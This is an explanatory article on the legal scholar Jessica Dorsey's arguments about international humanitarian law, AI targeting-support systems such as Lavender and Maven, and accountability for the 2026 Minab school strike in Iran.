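# Jessica Dorsey on legal accountability in human-machine military targeting

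## Who is Jessica Dorsey, and what law governs machine-assisted targeting?

Jessica Dorsey is an international lawyer at Utrecht University in the Netherlands who studies what the law of war requires when software helps soldiers choose what to attack. The law of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL), limits how armed forces fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. Its main rules on attacks took their present written form in a 1977 treaty, decades before the Israeli military in Gaza and the US military in Iran reportedly used AI to help produce targets. Dorsey argues that these rules still bind the people who plan and order such attacks. She worries that fast, opaque systems used on a large scale weaken the human judgement the rules depend on and make responsibility harder to trace.

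Dorsey came to the subject through work on drones. Before joining Utrecht University, she coordinated the European Forum on Armed Drones at PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, according to her profile at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague. Utrecht now lists her as an assistant professor and an executive board member of Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war. With the conflict scholar Lauren Gould, she leads Utrecht's *Realities of Algorithmic Warfare*, a project on how armed forces develop and use AI and how this affects civilians. She is also managing editor of the international law blog Opinio Juris, where she has worked since 2012, according to her profile there. She belongs to a consortium that advises the Dutch defence ministry on protecting civilians, according to HCSS, a think tank in The Hague.

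Her main texts on AI and targeting, many of them written with others, are these:

- April 2024: Bo and Dorsey, in *The 'Need' for Speed*, argue on Opinio Juris that the pace and volume of machine-produced targets leave too little time for the checks the law demands. Marta Bo is a researcher at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague.
- May 2025: Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that software may reduce a commander's weighing of civilian harm to arithmetic. She wrote this policy note for the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a Dutch government initiative of which she is an expert member.
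- November 2025: Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, bring together engineering and law to ask how militaries could build legal requirements into a system from the start. Zena Assaad is an engineer at the Australian National University.
- January 2026: Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, expands the policy note into a history of "quantification logics", her term for turning legal and ethical judgements into numbers. The article is in volume 107 of the *International Review of the Red Cross*, an issue dated December 2025.
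- 2026: Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, take Israel's reported systems as a case study. They posted the paper in June 2025, and it now forms part of *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), volume 107 of the US Naval War College's *International Law Studies*.
- February and March 2026: Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, and again in *(Ir-)Responsible by Design* (2026), examine the dispute between the US defence department and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. The other authors are Ingvild Bode, Assaad and Neil Renic.
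- May 2026: Dorsey and Luke Moffett, a law professor in Belfast, coin a word for the stretching of legal categories under pressure from warring parties in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026).
- July 2026: Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, start from the US bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February, which killed at least 157 people. Taylor Kate Woodcock is a researcher at the Asser Institute.
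- August 2026: Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, turn to how companies and governments test the models that militaries use. Sarah Shoker formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team.

Like Airwars, Dorsey starts from the people a strike has killed. Shoker and Dorsey contrast official claims of precision with Airwars' count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the 2026 war. In doing so, Dorsey cites an organisation she helps govern. Airwars has also joined the debate about AI by publishing a critical report with the AI Now Institute, according to Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*.

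Dorsey's advisory work for the Dutch ministry, however, covers how to protect civilians while Dutch forces adopt AI, which presupposes that they will adopt it. She and Moffett say in the Lieber Institute post that they do not want to rule out military AI altogether. Her doctoral thesis, *Keeping Our Humanity* (Dorsey, 2026), treats limiting civilian harm as a strategic necessity as well as a legal duty, because operations that lose legitimacy lose public support.

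### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to analyse data and recommend actions to a human, who makes the decision. In targeting, the data might be drone footage, satellite images or intercepted calls, and the recommendation might be a building to bomb or a person to add to a target list. Some systems also help estimate the damage a strike would do around its target.

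Reporting on Gaza has made two Israeli systems, the Gospel and Lavender, the best-known examples. The American counterpart is Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that grew out of a project for analysing drone video. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) recounts a US Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2013, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their draft definition of December 2025, which Dorsey and colleagues quote, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Software that only recommends targets falls outside this definition because it does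 not "engage" them, however little thought a human gives to its recommendations.

Dorsey thinks this boundary has misdirected a decade of debate. In a 2025 UN submission hosted by the Asser Institute, Dorsey, Bo, Bode and Elke Schwarz give several reasons. The UN talks deal only with lethal autonomous weapons, and decision support has no comparable forum. Officials tend to assume that the person reviewing a system's output will catch its errors. Militaries also disclose little about how their systems work or how soldiers use them. Bo and Dorsey add that rules written for weapons are hard to apply to general-purpose software, such as the facial recognition that unlocks a phone but can also help find a person to kill.

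Shoker and Dorsey extend the complaint to the Anthropic dispute, in which the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. They call such "red lines" a low bar because they don't restrict the targeting software that AI companies are helping to build now.

The complaint of neglect was stronger in 2024 than it is today. The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) compared decision-support systems with autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), from the UN's June 2026 exchanges on military AI, also includes decision support among its concerns. It is still unclear whether those exchanges will lead to rules.

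Worrying about autonomous weapons first was also reasonable, because a person who receives a recommendation can refuse it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Dorsey does not dispute that a human gives the order, but she and her co-authors question how much is left to decide by then, which depends on the targeting procedure.

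### The joint targeting cycle

The US and NATO militaries choose, approve, strike and assess targets through a six-phase procedure called the joint targeting cycle. The phases overlap, and staff often return to an earlier one when new information arrives. Dorsey says the use of AI is growing mainly in phases 2, 3 and 5.

1. **End state and commander's objectives.** Commanders set out what the operation is meant to achieve.
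2. **Target development and prioritisation.** Analysts identify possible targets, check them against intelligence and rank them. *Reported AI use:* sifting surveillance data and nominating people or buildings.
3. **Capabilities analysis.** Planners compare the available weapons and estimate their effects, including harm to civilians. *Reported AI use:* modelling strike options and likely damage.
4. **Commander's decision and force assignment.** The commander approves the strike and allocates aircraft, artillery or other forces to it.
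5. **Mission planning and execution.** Forces prepare and carry out the strike, and should confirm that the target is still what they believed it to be. *Reported AI use:* supplying information and recommendations as the operation unfolds.
6. **Assessment.** Analysts work out what the strike did and feed the result into later operations.

In her summaries, Dorsey shortens the name of the fourth phase to "force assignment". The fuller title, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff guide for targeting students, suits her argument better because the commander decides in phase 4. By then the target has a rank, a proposed weapon and a damage estimate, so software used only in phases 2 and 3 could still determine most of what the commander sees.

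Sources disagree about how far this happens in practice, and the evidence is uneven. For Gaza, Bo and Dorsey rely heavily on *+972 Magazine*, which quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers describing hurried or missing checks. The legal magazine JUSTICE gives an account much closer to the Israeli military's own, in which the systems serve only the early, intelligence-gathering stage, and analysts and legal advisers review each target afterwards. Both accounts place the software early in the process, but they disagree about whether people properly check the targets afterwards.

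US officials have advertised the speed of the targeting systems they use against Iran, but the published figures conflict. Shoker and Dorsey write that the United States credits AI with roughly 1,000 targets a day, while Dorsey and Moffett, in the Lieber Institute post, report a US military claim of 1,000 an hour. The daily figure is more consistent with the roughly 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 38 days, about 340 a day, though a military can generate many more targets than it hits.

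### The rules on attacks

The 1977 treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Four of its rules matter most here, and they appear mostly in Articles 51 and 57.

*Distinction* is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 48 states the general principle and Article 51 applies it to civilians. Under Article 51(4)(a), an attack that is not directed at a specific military objective is indiscriminate, and so unlawful. Article 51(5)(a) forbids bombarding a whole district as though several separate military objectives in it were one. Under Article 52, an object such as a building or vehicle is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The timing matters for any stored list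 of targets, since a school that fighters used as a base last month may no longer be a military objective.

*Precautions in attack* are the practical steps that make distinction possible. Article 57(2) places them on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a lawful one;
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it;
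- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive;
- give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit.

"Feasible" here means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. A commander under fire is therefore required to do less checking than one planning a strike for next week. These duties apply from target development until the weapon is released.

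*Constant care*, in Article 57(1), is the broadest and least defined of the four. It requires forces to take constant care to spare civilians "in the conduct of military operations", a wider phrase than "attack". Bo and Dorsey read it as an obligation that lasts throughout hostilities. On that reading, it applies while staff are assembling data and setting up the software, before anyone has proposed a particular strike.

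*Proportionality* governs attacks on lawful targets that will also harm civilians. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) prohibit an attack if the expected deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker expected when deciding, so the actual death toll does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful. Lawyers ask what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available. The treaty sets no number of civilian deaths and no formula for weighing lives against military gain. Dorsey treats proportionality as a last safeguard, for harm that remains after commanders have taken every feasible precaution.

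### Which states the rules bind

The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the treaty. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom are parties, so NATO allies can follow the same targeting cycle under different treaty obligations.

Customary law narrows this gap because it also binds states that never joined the treaty. Custom arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. In its 2005 study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross listed distinction, proportionality and precautions as custom, and included constant care in its rule on precautions. The United States criticised the study's method, but both it and Israel accept that distinction, proportionality and a duty to take feasible precautions bind them. A government can still accept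 a principle as custom but contest the details of a treaty paragraph, and constant care is the most open to such disputes.

The duty to review new weapons is less firmly established. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to examine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Assaad and Dorsey say this duty "arguably" binds non-parties too, but acknowledge that scholars disagree.

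## How do the rules on attacks apply when a machine recommends the target?

The people who plan or decide on an attack have the same duties under Article 57 when software recommends the target. Dorsey's argument is about the order in which they carry out those duties, and whether they have enough time to do so when the software produces targets quickly.

### Precautions before proportionality

Dorsey treats proportionality as a last safeguard, so in her view planners first verify the target, then choose the weapon, timing and tactics, and only then ask whether the remaining harm would be excessive. One reason for this order is that planners cannot estimate the remaining harm until they know which weapon they will use and when. Dorsey adds that they must revisit the earlier steps whenever the situation changes.

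The order in which staff apply the rules can affect who lives. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a weapons store under a workshop. A daytime strike would probably kill ten workers, while a night strike would destroy the same weapons and probably kill nobody. Staff who start with proportionality might conclude that ten deaths are not excessive for so large a store, and bomb by day. That strike would still be unlawful if waiting until night was feasible, because waiting would probably have spared the workers.

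In the Lieber Institute post, Dorsey and Moffett write that states now tend to accept a level of civilian harm instead of taking the slower precautions first. The legal argument is stronger than the claim about a trend. Article 57 lists verification, then the choice of weapons and tactics, then the ban on disproportionate attacks. This fits Dorsey's order, although no sentence in the article requires that sequence. Assessing proportionality early can also protect civilians if it leads staff to drop a bad target sooner. For the trend, Dorsey relies mainly on the history of casualty thresholds and on reports from Gaza, and she does not compare strikes over time.

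### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel proposes buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender proposes people. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, describes the procedure that *+972 Magazine* reported. Lavender gave most residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and proposed as a target anyone who scored above a chosen threshold. A reviewer then checked only that the person was male, because the armed groups had no known female operatives. A second program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted operators when the person arrived home, and an attack followed.

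Bo and Dorsey also repeat the magazine's claims that the system was right about 90% of the time, and that officers could accept up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas member and hundreds for a senior commander. According to the magazine, officers often used unguided bombs on junior targets to save more expensive munitions, and sometimes nobody confirmed that the target was in the building. Bo and Dorsey conclude that it is very hard to see how forces working like this could meet their duties of verification and constant care.

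The Israeli military disputes the account. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It also points to the later reviews that *JUSTICE* describes. Wolf treats the magazine's report as an illustration without assuming it is true.

Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours, and ten people could do it in less than a day. If each name took an hour, 100 reviewers would need about 46 eight-hour days. If 10% of the entries were wrong, the list would contain 3,700 people who did not belong on it.

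These sums assume that:

- every name received one 20-second check;
- the 10% error rate applied evenly to the people on the list;
- no later check removed the mistakes.

The second assumption is reasonable, because *+972* reported that the 90% figure came from a manual check of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. But that check tested whether they were linked to Hamas, which does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Israel denies the third assumption. If analysts later investigated each person properly, the 20 seconds would be one step in a longer process, and many of the 3,700 would never have come under attack. Israel has not published the review records that could settle this.

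Even if the reports are accurate, an error rate does not prove a breach, because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and human analysts make mistakes too. Israel would find it harder to explain spending only 20 seconds on each check. Bombing a man in his home is usually a planned attack, so staff can often wait and check further. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. A commander could answer that a fleeting target required speed. That could justify particular strikes, but not a 20-second routine for tens of thousands of people.

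The Gospel's reported output also does not account for the whole pace of the bombing. Bo and Dorsey report that Israel once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel can produce more than 100 a day. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) notes that Israel announced strikes on 11,000 targets in the first weeks of the war, about 478 a day. At 100 a day, the Gospel would have supplied roughly a fifth of them. Unless its output was much higher, most of the targets came from elsewhere, such as older lists, human analysts or other software.

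### How fast was the campaign in Iran?

Dorsey's posts on the 2026 war give four measures of American speed, but only one is accurate as she and her co-authors state it.

- **1,000 targets a day.** Airwars reached this rate by combining American and Israeli targets. US forces alone announced just over 2,000 in four days, or about 500 a day. They did strike more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from a Washington think tank.
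- **1,000 targets an hour.** Two months after the Lieber Institute post reported this as a claim by US Central Command (CENTCOM), Woodcock and Dorsey called it an ambition. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* traces a similar number to army exercises with Maven, where the goal was 1,000 "tactical decisions" an hour. A tactical decision need not be a new target.
- **5,000 targets in 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by Grok.** Woodcock and Dorsey give these figures, but CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counted only about 6,000 targets after 13 days. The larger number may be a count of munitions. FPRI's *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) estimated that the United States and its partners fired 5,197, including missiles that shot down Iranian weapons. The 2,000 matches a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief, which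 Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* quotes. He said that Maven as a whole had helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in that time. He praised Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, but did not credit it with generating them all.
- **13,000 targets in 38 days.** This figure is sound. The 6 April edition of CENTCOM's fact sheet gives it, and so does a White House count that the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports.

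The campaign was very fast even by the corrected figures. Those figures do not show how quickly staff verified each target, because US forces began with a list that CENTCOM had built over years. CSIS found that the pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, and suggested that this was partly because identifying and validating new targets takes time.

An old target list is also dangerous because a building's use can change after analysts record it, as the strike on the Minab school illustrates. Woodcock and Dorsey therefore defend what engineers call "friction", the delays in a process. They argue that delays in targeting give people time to doubt the information and check it.

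### From hamlet scores to casualty cut-offs

Dorsey traces the move towards numbers, or "quantification logics", to the Vietnam War rather than to AI. During that war, the US military introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System. American advisers graded thousands of South Vietnamese hamlets each month on matters such as enemy presence and government control, and a computer used the grades to show how the war was progressing. The scores looked precise even though they rested on subjective judgements and some people manipulated them. Critics later called the habit of ignoring whatever is hard to measure the "McNamara fallacy", after the US defence secretary Robert McNamara.

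US forces later began estimating civilian harm with software that predicts how far a blast will reach and how many people are likely to be nearby. One such tool became known as "Bugsplat". Dorsey objects that these models often leave out secondary explosions and longer-term effects, such as the loss of a water supply. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the model left out much of the harm.

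If planners estimated that a strike would kill more civilians than the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the decision went to a higher level. The cut-off could be zero, in which case any expected civilian death required senior approval.

These cut-offs were in use by 2003, earlier than the 2011 date Dorsey gives for their introduction. She herself mentions a threshold of 30 in Operation Iraqi Freedom, which began in 2003. That July, Michael Gordon reported in *The New York Times* that air commanders had needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The 2011 date may refer to a later formal version. Dorsey says the Pentagon had dropped the cut-offs from its doctrine by 2018, although they continued to influence allies.

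Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, explains that the cut-offs told officers when to pass a decision to a superior, not whether a strike was lawful. Under a cut-off of 30, a strike expected to kill five people could still be disproportionate, in which case the officer would have to refuse it. Dorsey accepts that this was the purpose, but argues that the cut-off still influences officers, who may come to treat any expected death toll below it as acceptable and look less hard for ways to reduce the harm.

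Gordon's report gives her some support. Commanders proposed more than 50 strikes above the threshold, and Rumsfeld approved them all. That could mean the senior review was weak, or that commanders had already rejected the bad proposals.

Corn's defence depends on officers still weighing each strike that falls below the cut-off. An intelligence officer whom Dorsey quotes from *+972* says this did not happen in Gaza. Soldiers could kill 20 civilians along with anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform, "even without special permission". If that is accurate, a rule about who decides had become a standard allowance of civilian deaths, which the proportionality rule does not permit. The fault would lie in how officers used the number, since a cut-off of zero would have sent every strike expected to kill civilians to someone more senior.

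### How software can influence the person who decides

Dorsey expects AI to strengthen the pull of numbers in three ways. The evidence for each comes mostly from outside the armed forces.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Bo and Dorsey note that people defer to machines more when they are under stress, short of time or facing a complex problem, all of which are common in targeting. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which Dorsey cites, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of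 the public, so the results do not show how often officers over-trust Maven, but they suggest that a short introductory course could make the problem worse.

**Anchoring** happens when an early number pulls later judgements towards it. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of people, then asked them what share of UN members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Dorsey worries that the damage estimate from phase 3 of the targeting cycle could have the same effect. A commander who has seen "four civilians" may stay close to four in phase 4, even after learning that a family has moved in next door. Neither she nor Corn cites an experiment that tests this on commanders, although one would be fairly easy to run.

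**Deskilling** is the loss of an ability through lack of use. Dorsey points to medicine, where the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

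Dorsey describes this as a decline in detecting cancer, but the study measured detection of adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. The study was also observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The result is still worrying because the drop appeared within months and among experts. Armed forces would find a similar decline harder to notice, because they have no easily counted measure, like a doctor's detection rate, for judgements about excessive harm.

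### Can AI improve verification?

Supporters argue that these systems give people more time to think. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how analysts used to gather information from separate systems, some of it on paper printouts, while hours of drone video went unwatched. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that his staff had spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Maven now brings the sources together on one map, marks possible targets and lets people confirm or reject the labels. CSIS concludes that this can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous.

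The claim is plausible, but CSIS offers no error rates to support it. The gain also depends on whether commanders and their staff use the time they save to study each target more closely or to approve more targets. Shoker and Dorsey make a similar point about a Pentagon tool. In an exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97%, but a faster check is not necessarily more accurate.

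In her policy note, Dorsey accepts that some AI tools may prevent violations, and she and Shoker argue that better technology can raise the legal standard. If a system makes an extra check feasible, a force that has the system may have to carry out the check.

Wolf divides targeting into stages, from deciding which groups are lawful targets, through choosing the features by which software recognises their members, to locating a particular person. He shows that forces can take precautions at each stage. With a system like Lavender, for example, they could raise the score a person must reach before the software proposes him as a target. The software would then miss more fighters but probably flag fewer civilians. Wolf observes that earlier writing, including Bo and Dorsey's, concentrated on the human reviewer at the end. His approach fits Dorsey's wider argument about constant care and gives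 militaries a way to use these systems more lawfully without relying on the reviewer to catch every error.

Writers disagree less about the law here than the debate over Gaza suggests. Wolf lists Michael Schmitt, a prominent American scholar of the law of war, among the many who stress the duty to verify targets when forces use software to recommend them. Writers who agree on this duty can still disagree about whether Israeli or American staff fulfilled it.

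### What machines can do and what the law asks of people

Dorsey often supports her case with claims about what AI cannot do. She and Moffett call AI systems "stochastic parrots" that do not understand context. In the policy note, she writes that algorithmic systems cannot handle ambiguity or interpret an enemy's intentions, partly because their processing is "deterministic". Woodcock and Dorsey, by contrast, object to language models because they are probabilistic. Each criticism could apply to a different kind of software, but neither describes all military AI.

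The claim about context is out of date for the strongest models of late 2026. These models can work through long and contradictory documents, explain what is uncertain and change their conclusions when they receive new information. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson, whom CSIS cites, that language models already help analysts interpret an enemy's intent. This does not show that they judge proportionality well in war. The pattern-matching software that scores people or labels vehicles is also often much simpler than these models. Even a capable model can be wrong because nobody gave it the relevant facts, such as that a family moved in yesterday. But Dorsey's case would be weak if it depended on machines never improving.

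Her legal argument does not depend on this. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the test of proportionality is what a reasonable military commander would have concluded. Commanders may rely on advice, as they have always relied on intelligence officers and maps, but they must still make the decision themselves, however good the advice is.

Better systems would make it harder to say how much a commander should check. If software identified targets more reliably than experienced staff, the duty to do everything feasible could require a commander to consult it. Rejecting its warning that a building was full of civilians would be difficult to defend. A recommendation to attack would still need scrutiny, because the commander has to judge whether the military gain justifies the expected deaths. The treaty does not specify how long that scrutiny must take or how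 much of the underlying evidence the commander must see.

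## Who answers when a machine-assisted strike is unlawful?

When civilians die because a commander checked too little, lawyers ask whether the state is responsible, whether anyone committed a war crime, and whether a superior is liable for a subordinate's crime. Each question has its own rules, so evidence strong enough to show that a state broke the law may be too weak to convict anyone.

### State, individual and superior responsibility

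Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, **state responsibility** covers everything a state's armed forces do, and the state must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, to which the United States is a party, contains almost the same rule. A state that fails to take feasible steps to verify a target is responsible even without proof that it meant to harm civilians. However, many lawyers think a state does not breach the rule of distinction if its forces reasonably believed the target was military.

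**Individual criminal responsibility** requires a guilty state of mind. Article 85 of the Protocol treats attacks on civilians as grave breaches if the attacker acts "wilfully". The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that this includes recklessness, where the attacker knows of a serious risk that the target is civilian and attacks anyway. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) criminalises "intentionally directing" attacks against civilians, and the court's judges have read the statute's general rule on intent as excluding recklessness. Negligence, or failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed, is not enough under either approach.

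**Superior responsibility** applies when a subordinate commits a crime and the superior fails to prevent or punish it. Under Article 86(2) of the Protocol, the superior must have known about the crime or had information that should have led them to conclude it was happening or would happen. The ICC statute requires that a military commander "knew or [...] should have known". Carelessness can therefore be enough, but only for a subordinate's crime. If everyone lower down made an honest mistake, there is no crime for which the superior can be held responsible. Software cannot count as the subordinate because it cannot commit a crime.

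Dorsey writes mainly about whether an attack broke the law of war and what the commander knew. She and Moffett say in the Lieber Institute post that relying on AI does not absolve commanders and that the resulting harm could amount to a war crime, but they do not go through the elements of the crime. Bo, an international criminal lawyer, has done more of that work. Woodcock and Dorsey use the phrase "knew or should have known" but do not discuss superior responsibility as a separate doctrine.

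### The strike on the Minab school

US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hour of the war. About 260 pupils were there, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), in which Bo discusses the case.

There is no final death toll. A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The local prosecutor counted 156 (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026), and Iranian state media reported 168 (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). In March, the Asser Institute put the toll at 175 or more.

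The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound and had once been part of it. By 2016 a wall separated the two, and recent satellite images showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building as a military site. Officers are supposed to check old DIA records against newer imagery before a strike, according to *New York Times* reporting cited in Natali Gbele's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026).

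Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that analysts had raised concerns about the school's classification years earlier. They also cite a former DIA analyst, who told a Sky documentary that colleagues routinely warned senior staff about records that nobody had reviewed for years. DIA rules required staff to recheck each developed target every three to five years. If the school site fell under those rules, staff should have rechecked it about two or three times between 2016 and the strike.

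Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Bo accepted that account at the time and thought Claude, Anthropic's language model, was unlikely to have been the main cause. In October, Bloomberg published a different account from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, which EconoTimes summarises:

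- military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility;
- Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day;
- some CENTCOM staff placed too much trust in Maven's recommendations;
- Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes;
- specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, partly because of staff cuts.

Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. It is still unclear which part of Maven produced the recommendation, what the people who approved the strike saw on their screens, and how long they spent on it.

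The Pentagon could probably answer these questions. Its investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Admiral Cooper said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, but the government has not directly accepted responsibility. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 23 October.

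### What the UN mission found

In September, the UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the compound. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report* that the mission also found that the United States had acted "wilfully", in the sense of recklessly, and that its failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence".

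The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. Some lawyers who oppose the war also criticized them. Opinio Juris, the blog Dorsey helps edit, published *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), which quotes the mission's caveat that it had received no US response to its requests for information.

The mission's report is the most authoritative public finding so far, but it is not legally binding, and its "reasonable grounds" standard is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal trial. The report also attributes a state of mind to the United States as a whole, whereas a prosecutor would have to show what a particular person knew.

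No international criminal court can currently hear the case, because neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction, but its own officials, whom the mission accuses of crimes against humanity, could then face prosecution.

### Was the strike reckless?

Woodcock and Dorsey published their argument in July, before the UN findings and Bloomberg's October report. It has four steps:

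1. Intelligence staff knew that the target records were out of date.
2. AI-enabled software turned those records into targets quickly and left fewer chances to check them.
3. Commanders therefore knew, or should have known, that they might attack civilian buildings.
4. The strike was therefore arguably reckless, not a genuine accident.

The evidence about old records is fairly strong, but it includes two warnings that differ in how specific they are. The former analyst described neglect across a database of hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, which would give a commander reason to check carefully. The other warning, about this school, would be much better evidence of recklessness, but Woodcock and Dorsey do not say who received it.

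Their claim about software had little direct support in July. Bloomberg's report has since strengthened that claim, but it does not show that the strike would have gone differently without Maven. Planners working through the same records by hand could have picked the same building, and the missing specialists might have caught the mistake whatever software the planners used. Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but they argue that it carried the error into an operation faster than people could find it.

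Software could also have prevented the error. Bo says that platforms like Maven can flag old data and prompt users to look at newer images. If staff failed to set up those functions properly, she argues, that failure itself breached the duty to take feasible precautions.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "should have known" to "reckless". A commander who should have known about a risk but did not was negligent, while a reckless commander knew about the risk and went ahead. Proof that commanders should have known could show that the attack was unreasonable under the law of war, but it would not prove that the person who ordered it committed a war crime. Woodcock and Dorsey do say the analyst's account still needs to be substantiated.

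Bo tries to close this gap by inference. She says a gross failure to take precautions, though not a war crime in itself, can be evidence that the attackers intended the harm or consciously accepted the risk. She thinks the failure at Minab was so obvious that the attackers would struggle to argue otherwise.

Louis Perez (2026), a French legal scholar, reaches the opposite conclusion in *AI, international law, and the Minab test*. He thinks the United States is responsible as a state but that the strike was not a war crime, because the attackers lacked intent. He accepts that knowingly using a flawed system could imply indirect intent.

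Which of them is right depends partly on whether a court would accept recklessness as enough for liability, and partly on what the people who approved the strike knew, which the Pentagon's files may show.

### Can an analyst's knowledge count against a commander?

Whether the analysts' warnings reached the commander hardly matters for state responsibility, because DIA and CENTCOM both belong to the United States. The United States could almost certainly have checked the building. Gbele cites legal scholar Marko Milanovic's point that journalists identified the school from public sources. The United States and Israel also chose when to start the war, so it would be hard to argue that an emergency left no time to check a fixed building.

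Perez adds that Iran broke its duty to keep civilians away from military targets by putting a school beside a base. Even if he is right, under Article 51(8) of the Protocol one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians.

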